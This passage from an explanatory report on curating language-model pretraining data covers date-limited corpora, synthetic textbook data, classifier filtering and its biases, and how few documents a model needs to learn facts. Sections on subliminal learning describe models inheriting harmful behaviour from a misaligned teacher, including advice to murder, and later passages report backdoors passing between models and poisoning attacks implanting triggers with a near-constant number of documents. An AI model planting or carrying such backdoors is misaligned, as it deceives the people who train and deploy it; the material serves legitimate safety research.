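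| talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about 1.6 billion parameters, scored 50.8 per cent on ARC-Easy and 48.8 per cent on HellaSwag. talkie has about eight times as many parameters but did only slightly better.

These models recall little even of their own period, as the second-to-last column shows, so their low recall of later events in the last column is less reassuring than it looks. TimeCapsuleLLM recalls no later events, but this is almost no evidence against leakage because it recalls hardly any earlier ones. TypewriterLM recalls about a fifth of earlier events and 0.6 per cent of later ones. If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, about 3 per cent of later events would have leaked into its corpus. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an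 event from the period, or lower, because a model can sometimes elaborate on a question by guessing.

A list of events can also miss leaks that a direct question would reveal. When Luo and colleagues required the correct year as well, talkie failed on all 1,025 later events, although its developers had already found that it knew about the post-war order. The researchers add that a model might have absorbed later social values, which no list of events would detect.

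Other developers set date limits for economic forecasting, where a model that has read about a stock market crash may appear to predict it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish from before 1918, lists several such families of models. ChronoGPT, for example, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives a formal definition of leakage that covers post-training as well. For a text $r$, it defines

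$$t_r = \max\{t_r^{\text{pre}}, t_r^{\text{ift}}\}$$

The first term is 1 if $r$ is in the dated pretraining text and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for the instruction examples used in post-training. Both terms must be 0 for any text used to evaluate the model, so a perfectly dated pretraining corpus is not enough.

It is hard to make sure the second term is 0 when the examples are modern. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a small modern model to keep only "timeless" examples, which mostly concern mathematics, code and the format of answers. That model's prompt treats the statement that React 18 introduced a certain feature as timeless, because a historical fact won't go out of date. But React 18, a tool for building websites, came out in 2022, so a model with an earlier cutoff would learn from that statement about something that happened after its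 cutoff.

### Choosing for simplicity or licence

Some developers choose simple text to find out how little a model needs. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research built TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they asked for each one to include words picked at random from a list of about 1,500. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than talkie, learned to write several paragraphs of consistent English with nearly perfect grammar and to do some simple reasoning. Earlier models with more than ten times as many parameters had rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words.

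So a model can be fluent without a large corpus or much knowledge of the world. But a model trained only on TinyStories is useless for almost anything except telling stories to small children. The corpus excludes virology about as thoroughly as any curator could want, but it also excludes nearly everything else.

Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues, also at Microsoft, applied a similar idea to programming in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of code that a classifier had picked for its educational value and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, more than many much larger models of the time. But it was a narrow model that worked mainly in Python, had learned little about less common software libraries and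 performed badly when the prompt contained errors.

Microsoft later extended the approach to general knowledge. The "Phi-3 Technical Report" acknowledges that the smallest phi-3 model did poorly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and attributes this to the model being too small to store many facts. It suggests connecting the model to a search engine. Textbook-style data can teach a small model to reason well for its size, but it doesn't increase the number of facts the model can store.

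Selecting texts by licence works at a larger scale. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, books, code and government documents. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. They did well on tests of academic knowledge and programming but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because people seldom put an open licence on casual writing. They also scored well below the Qwen3 model of similar size, which Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens.

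Licences, like dates, were hard to verify, because people sometimes upload other people's work under an open licence they had no right to grant. The developers also tried to avoid text written by models trained on unlicensed material, because the legal status of such text was unclear.

These standards keep out dangerous knowledge only by accident. The Common Pile includes a lot of biomedical research because much of it is openly licensed. A cutoff at the end of 1930 would exclude nerve agents, which German chemists first made in 1936, and genetic engineering, but not mustard gas, which armies had used in the First World War.

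### What machine-written text carries over

TinyStories and phi both depend on text written by a larger model, which can pass on what that model learned from the open web even when web pages themselves are excluded. The phi-1.5 technical report says that the model, which saw almost no web pages during training, could still produce toxic and biased text, though less than comparable models.

Reading the generated text carefully should catch facts that it states openly, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned another copy, the student,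 on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had learned harmful behaviour from training on insecure computer code. This time, they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The students still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original model. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) takes its title from the advice of a model trained on such a teacher's output.

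The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why, and its simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose that both models begin with the same weights, and that learning to love owls moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. Its outputs on any prompt then change by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

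$$s = \eta J^\top J d$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is therefore

$$s \cdot d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. A student that imitates the teacher on lists of numbers tends to move towards the teacher on owls as well. If the student begins with different weights, it has a different $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds. In a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, Qureshi compares the pattern in the numbers to a fingerprint specific to the model.

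How much this matters for ordinary training is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the number of added weights was intermediate, and it often vanished when the student's test prompts looked different from its training prompts. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier trained without it. The student learned only to imitate a teacher's unrelated outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits.

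Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 notes that the researchers considered the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, too simple to show how more complex ones might spread. *Beyond Owls* (2026) claims that learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) can also pass between models in this way.

The need for a shared base model suggests, as a precaution, generating training text with a model unrelated to the one being trained. This would not keep out facts that the text states openly, and it may not always keep out attitudes. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive attitudes toward Catholicism, Stalin or New York City passed between unrelated families of models through normal-looking text. Prose can convey an attitude through word choice and examples, so this transfer may work quite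 differently from transfer through the lists of numbers.

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment that used no teacher. Long and Paulo fine-tuned models on lists of truly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, and made the training ignore some of the numbers that pushed the other way. This changed the animal that the model named. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so nobody could have found the preference by inspecting the lists alone. The influence came entirely from the choice of which numbers to ignore. talkie's modern judge also worked by selection, changing how talkie writes by ranking answers that talkie itself had written.

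## How do filters stand in for human readers?

Developers who want trillions of tokens cannot choose texts as strictly as talkie's developers did. They collect much of the web and use a program to remove what they don't want. People still decide what the program looks for, which examples it learns from and how many mistakes they will accept.

### From a definition to a removed document

Someone first has to define the filter's target, which is difficult because subjects overlap. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine and keep biology, and in one of their tests they counted virology and anatomy as medicine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects models trained on it, targets text that shows intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans, a much broader definition that covers film plots as well as technical essays.

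The next step is to label a sample of documents. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic, as medical or not. They then trained a classifier on the labels. A classifier of this kind gives each new document a score between 0 and 1, and the developers remove any document that scores above a threshold they choose.

To check the classifier, developers run it on labelled documents that it didn't see in training. They often report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

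$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score is close to 1 only when both are high. Rathi and Radford's document classifier reached 0.94.

Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that, when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas the aim is to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and the two don't fully overlap.

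The check may also miss the classifier's mistakes. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, acknowledges using the same classifier to select its training text and define some of its test text. If that classifier misses text from some branch of medicine, those tests won't reveal the gap, so the study also used outside texts and benchmarks.

### Five ways to score a document

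A blocklist takes the least computation of any filter, because a program only has to search for words. *Alignment Pretraining* used a handwritten list, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", that aimed to catch all 230 target documents in a labelled set while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. Even if a list caught all of 230 randomly chosen target documents, it could plausibly miss up to 1.3 per cent of such documents overall, by the formula for clean samples. The real miss rate could be higher here, because the list was designed to fit the labelled set.

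A word-statistics classifier such as FastText learns how strongly each word, or pair of neighbouring words, indicates the target, then combines this evidence across the whole document. It can learn that "virus" next to "computer" is probably harmless, but it ignores most word order, so it can't follow an argument.

A fine-tuned language model uses much more of the context. It needs labelled examples but doesn't have to be large. Rathi and Radford pretrained a 224-million-parameter classifier on educational web pages and medical papers. It labelled single tokens with an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on a general model of 395 million parameters.

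Developers can also give a large language model a written definition and ask it whether a document fits the definition. This method needs no labelled training set, but the large model has to process every document.

The holdout-loss method compares two models. One is an ordinary base model, and the other, the "canary", has been specialised in the target domain by fine-tuning or by placing target documents in its prompt. For a document $d$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

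$$s(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log p_{\text{canary}}(d) - \log p_{\text{base}}(d)\right]$$

A nursery rhyme is easy for both models to predict, so its score is near zero. A passage on nerve agents is easier for the canary to predict than for the other model, so it gets a high score.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared methods of all five kinds at Anthropic. The table gives their results, except for the blocklist's accuracy figures, which come from O'Brien and colleagues, who used a different test.

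| Kind of filter | Relative cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Lowest | Recall 98%, precision 44–58% |
| Word statistics (FastText) | Orders of magnitude below a small language model | F1 below 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned small language model | Moderate | F1 0.94 |
| Prompted large language model | Too high to scan a whole corpus | F1 0.96 |
| Holdout loss with large models | High | F1 below 0.94 |

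### Why rare targets make filters imprecise

A filter that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the documents it removes, if the target is rare in the corpus. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a corpus has 1 billion documents and that 0.1 per cent of them, or 1 million, are on target. The filter has a recall of 95 per cent and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless documents. It catches 950,000 target documents, misses 50,000 and wrongly removes about 10 million harmless ones:

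$$\text{precision} = \frac{950{,}000}{950{,}000 + 9{,}990{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

The same filter has an F1 of 0.16 on this corpus, but on a test set with equal numbers of target and harmless documents it would have a precision of 99 per cent and an F1 of 0.97. The precision figures for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist likewise come from test sets with a large share of target documents, about a third in one of them.

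False alarms fall mostly on subjects close to the target, so losing 10 million documents out of a billion can remove a large share of the material on those subjects. If the corpus had 20 million documents on ordinary biology and nearly all the false alarms were among them, the filter would remove nearly half of the documents on ordinary biology.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold, but the filter then misses more of the content it is meant to catch. The next table continues the invented example, with the original filter in the middle row.

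| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Target documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1 million | 44% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 million | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium removes about 60 more harmless documents for each extra target document caught, and lowering it from medium to low removes about 1,000. In a real case, O'Brien and colleagues tried their classifier at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105. It removed 2 per cent of mid-training documents at the higher threshold and 5 per cent at the lower one.

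The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a document that should be removed than to remove one that should be kept. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the highest F1, which treats recall and precision as equally important. Someone worried about weapons might accept many more false alarms. When Rathi and Radford removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, aggressive filtering made models worse at everything, but larger models came closer to losing only medical knowledge. They argue that a developer with enough computing power can therefore get good results from a poor classifier by setting a low threshold.

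Running two filters in sequence also helps. Suppose a blocklist flags 8 per cent of the invented corpus, including 98 per cent of the target documents, and only these 80 million documents go on to the classifier. The classifier then raises about 790,000 false alarms instead of 10 million, and precision rises to 54 per cent, while overall recall falls only to 93 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because the harmless documents that the blocklist flags are full of virology terms, and a classifier is likely to get those wrong. The saving in computation is more certain. O'Brien and colleagues used this kind of sequence, and their filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

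### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen and colleagues tried six classification methods for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. One was a small language model fine-tuned on harmful and harmless examples. For others, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. They also tried holdout loss and FastText, and used a list of dangerous names to score each document by how densely those names occurred in it.

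They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For harmful ones, a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions. The prompted classifier did best on this test, followed by the fine-tuned one. They left the list of names out of the test because it was only meant to catch certain kinds of harm.

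Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They tried it alone, with the list of names, and in a two-step combination with the prompted classifier. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but doesn't measure how much it missed.

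The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Otherwise the filtered model might have done worse simply because it had less training data.

With the fine-tuned classifier alone and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues measured the fall relative to the part of the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing:

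$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The unfiltered model scored as if it could answer about 12 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest. For the filtered model, the share it could answer was about 8 per cent. Scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science did not drop significantly at this threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy.

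This is good evidence that filtering can remove some knowledge without doing much other harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the relative reduction could plausibly be between about 22 and 44 per cent. The unfiltered model also scored low, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that would score 70 or 80 per cent without filtering.

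Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names. Adding the prompted classifier made results worse. The two-step filter had the best test score, but it slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it.

Chen and colleagues suggest the test documents were too unlike real ones. A model's answer to an exam question is short and usually stays on one subject, while a web page may mention a dangerous technique in the middle of a history of chemical warfare. Anthropic noticed a similar problem with its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, because real conversations often fell into grey areas that synthetic examples captured poorly. Chen and colleagues also think harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn the nuances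 from examples.

The way the two classifiers were combined may have contributed. If the second step reviewed only documents the first had flagged, which would have saved compute, it could only put documents back into the corpus, and it would have restored any harmful page that didn't match the wording of the constitution. This could explain why the filter removed too little, but not why the score rose, which may have been chance.

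### What the C4 blocklist removed

The best-documented case of a filter removing the wrong text is C4, a web corpus. Its builders removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

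The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that remained, presumably because a longer document has more chances to include a listed word. O'Brien and colleagues' two-term rule is milder but also tends to remove longer documents.

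Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In a hand-checked sample, 22 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

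The blocklist also removed 42 per cent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 per cent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent for White-aligned English. These labels came from a program trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language read C4 documents that the same program had classified as African American English. Even among documents classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, the readers found features of the language in only 23 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42 per cent figure is therefore unreliable, but the blocklist probably did remove African American English disproportionately, since all the grammatical features detected by a separate program were rarer after the blocklist was applied.

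The blocklist also left plenty of offensive text behind. The readers judged 28.9 per cent of the remaining texts in African American Language inappropriate for a model to produce, often because they contained listed words that had been respelled or disguised with asterisks. The readers agreed little on this question, so the figure is rough. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and in what setting, and hateful text may contain no listed word.

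### Do better classifiers avoid these mistakes?

More sophisticated filters make some of the same mistakes. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages, and 13 of them gave lower scores to African American Language than to mainstream White English. African American Language made up 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

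*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tests GPT-3's quality filter on US high school newspapers. According to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter tended to rate writing from larger, urban and wealthier schools more highly. *AboutMe* (2024) tests ten filters on pages where website owners describe themselves, and finds that removal rates varied with the owner's topic and region.

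Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on sentences from Common Crawl that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database. C4's blocklist removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3 per cent of those naming Western men. Some of this gap reflects the filter working as intended, because the Western women it and similar filters removed most often were pornographic actors. But the filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. A toxicity classifier that an earlier team had used to clean the Pile flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences flagged by the classifier used for the first OLMo models' training corpus. Quality filters were a poor substitute for these classifiers. One trained to prefer Wikipedia-like text removed 15 per cent of all sentences but kept more than 90 per cent of the harmful ones.

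These studies concern offensive text, and a filter for weapons knowledge would probably wrongly remove other kinds of writing, such as public-health advice or news about epidemics. They still show that removal counts and a single accuracy score can hide large losses in one kind of text. Developers can find such losses by sampling the documents they removed, and Dodge and colleagues recommend making this a standard part of documenting a corpus.

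Filtering is harder in languages other than English, since labelled examples are scarce in most of them. Detectors trained in one language may misread idioms, reclaimed slurs and dialect in another, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports toxicity classifiers for only nine languages. In each language, the developers removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores. Removing a fixed share is simple, but it takes out too much where toxic text is rare and too little where it is common.

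*WanJuanSiLu* (2025) presents a corpus for languages with little text online, along with a classifier for pornography, gambling, drugs and violence. In testing, the classifier caught 72 per cent of harmful documents, and 58.9 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmful. These figures and its results on harmless documents imply that about one test document in nine was harmful. If only one in a hundred were harmful on the open web, about 11 per cent of the documents flagged by the same classifier would be harmful, and it would still miss more than a quarter of the harmful text.

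## How little text is enough for a model to learn something?

Text that a filter misses matters only if a model can learn from it, so developers need to know how much text on a subject can stay in a corpus before the model learns the subject. Some of the best evidence comes from translation, because several models have learned this skill from text that nobody meant to include in their training data.

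### The French that a filter missed

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, after removing pages that weren't in English. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a language detector then found only 10 megabytes of French in the corpus, or one part in 4,000. Researchers who trained translation systems without paired sentences typically used about 500 times as much French.

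The team put a few English sentences and their French translations in the prompt, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several systems built for the purpose but fell far short of the best one's 33.5. GPT-2 already wrote good English, so in this direction it only had to learn what French words meant from the stray French in its training data.

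Some of this French sat inside English pages. One page in the corpus quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2's French as a sign that models can learn from short runs of tokens in documents that are mostly about something else. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents would have to delete the entire document to remove such a run.

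Ten megabytes is a tiny share of the corpus, but it is roughly 1.7 million words, the length of nearly twenty novels. A common word such as "de" would occur tens of thousands of times in that much French. The example therefore shows that a model can learn something from a small share of a corpus, but not that it can learn from only a handful of sentences.

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could also translate, although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched its 780 billion tokens of training text for accidental examples. One program labelled the language of each token, and another compared the meanings of sentences within a passage to find translated pairs. The researchers found over 30 million pairs between English and 44 other languages, in only 0.34 per cent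 of the passages.

They then trained smaller models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each. Examples with translations made up 0.5 per cent of this text. In further runs, they replaced these examples with other bilingual text, then replaced all bilingual text with text in single languages, and finally used only English. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

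| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score by well over half and the larger one's by less than a tenth. With five examples in the prompt, the scores fell by 5.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. Even when trained only on English, the larger model could translate to some extent, though only from languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it learned from foreign text that their language detector had missed, and from the resemblance between languages that share a script. A better filter would help with the missed text but not with the resemblance, because developers want to keep the English text that reveals it.

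### How many mentions a fact needs

Mentions of a fact are easier to count than examples of a skill. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with how accurately models whose training data were public answered the questions.

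BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. If accuracy rises evenly with each tenfold increase between these points, it is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 15\% + 10\% \times \log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant documents. This line is only a rough fit through two published figures, but it captures the main pattern. A model learns something from very few documents, and each further gain takes ten times as many.

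Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested people who could read the background text and found that they did best on those questions. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model could seldom answer those either.

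Their counts overstate how much text a model needs. When they read 300 of the documents counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten such documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and controlling how often they appear. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes such a test on models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 mentions and levelled off at around 1,000. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports experiments with real facts, in which models consistently learned a fact better when relevant documents were added to the training text and worse when they were removed. But models still failed to learn some facts after the additions and still learned others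 after the removals.

Repetition also affects how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people and measured the stored knowledge in bits. A birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes

$$\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16 \text{ bits}$$

They counted each statement of a fact as one exposure, whatever the wording, so a model can be exposed to a fact many times in a single pass through a corpus. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

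These models were trained only on biographies. When seven eighths of the training tokens were instead what Allen-Zhu and Li call junk, storage of the useful facts fell steeply, especially for facts with few exposures. The right-hand column below gives the losses they report, converted into bits.

| Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter, useful text only | Bits per parameter, seven eighths junk |
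|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | not reported | 0.33 |
| 600 | not reported | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. The researchers compare this token to a web address placed before each page. So a developer who labels documents with their source could make it easier for the model to learn from a specialised site that the filter missed.

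*How much can language models memorize?*, a later paper, estimates a higher total capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on data with no general patterns to learn. The difference hardly matters for a narrow subject. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. A model of that size has plenty of room for a dangerous subject, so whether it learns the subject depends mostly on the composition of the training text.

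### Why larger models learn rarer facts

A small model can fail to learn a fact even after thousands of exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed fictional biographies with educational web pages. With 320,000 biographies, a model of 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until the biographies made up about 30 per cent of the training text. A model of 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30 per cent of the text, but about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent.

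Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 per cent, the smaller model still recalled almost none of the biographies after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because by Allen-Zhu and Li's way of counting, 320,000 such biographies hold less than 20 million bits, which even a model this small could store.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as competition for the model's capacity. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity $M$ as

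$$L_{\text{web}}(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers this loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Spending it on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to $f$, the frequency with which the fact appears in the training text. Training reduces the total loss, so it favours the fact only if $f$ exceeds a threshold:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

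A small model improves more by using its limited capacity to learn grammar and common phrases than by learning a rare fact. A larger model has already learned most of these common patterns, so it can learn facts that appear less often in the training text.

To test the formula, the researchers made some biographies much more frequent than others and found the rarest ones that models of each size could recall. This threshold frequency fell in proportion to $M^{1.152}$, close to the exponent of 1.283 that they had predicted from the loss on web text. The measured exponent implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models showed a similar trend when tested on real facts from Wikidata. However, the rate varied between families, and the researchers had to estimate each fact's frequency from Wikipedia page views.

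These thresholds apply to each fact, not to a whole subject. A share of 20 per cent is large, but it is split among the details of 320,000 people, and one person's details do not help to predict another's. French made up only 0.025 per cent of GPT-2's corpus, but it has a small core of very common words. A filter that leaves 0.01 per cent of a subject in the corpus may therefore leave enough for a model to learn the subject's most repeated facts but not the others.

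Tests on small models can overstate how well a filter will work on larger ones. If a filter misses the same fraction of target text however large the corpus grows, the missed facts stay equally frequent, but larger models can learn facts that appear less frequently. A small model may then show little knowledge of the filtered topic, while a much larger one trained on the same mix learns some of the missed facts. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that their filter became more effective as models grew, because they measured how far filtered models fell behind unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model can know more medicine than a smaller one and still be further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

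Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated BLOOM's results on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters to match people, or a quintillion according to another passage in the paper. Both figures are too far beyond the data to take literally, since the smaller is thousands of times the size of the largest model tested and the larger is millions of times its size. Still, increasing size alone is clearly a slow way for a model to learn rare facts.

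A model needs much less text to learn a deliberately planted behaviour than to learn a subject. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same number of planted documents could implant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones trained on far more clean text. Every planted document can reinforce the same link between trigger and response, but a subject consists of thousands of facts, so the same number of documents mentions each one far less often. The documents a filter misses also come from writers who weren't trying to teach a model anything.

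### What a model could learn from 50,000 missed documents

In the previous section's invented example, the filter missed 50,000 of the million target documents in a corpus of a billion. If these were as long as the average document in Olmo 3's pool, they would contain about 47 million tokens, or 35 million words. That is about twenty times as much text as the French in GPT-2's corpus, though as a share of the whole corpus it is only a fifth as large.

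Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, so the missed documents would hold at most about 24 million bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could store many times that amount, even at the 0.05 bits per parameter measured for rare facts mixed with junk data.

What the model learns depends on how the 50,000 documents are distributed across facts. If the filter missed documents at random, 5 per cent of the mentions of each fact would remain. The table applies the rough line for BLOOM to facts with different numbers of mentions before filtering.

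| Relevant documents before filtering | Relevant documents left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 55% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45% | 32% |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 25% |

Removing 95 per cent of the text costs only 13 percentage points in each row, because accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of documents. A filter has to catch nearly everything before a model stops knowing the best-known facts of a subject. Rare facts are much easier to remove. If only 10 documents in the original corpus mentioned a fact, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them survives:

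$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

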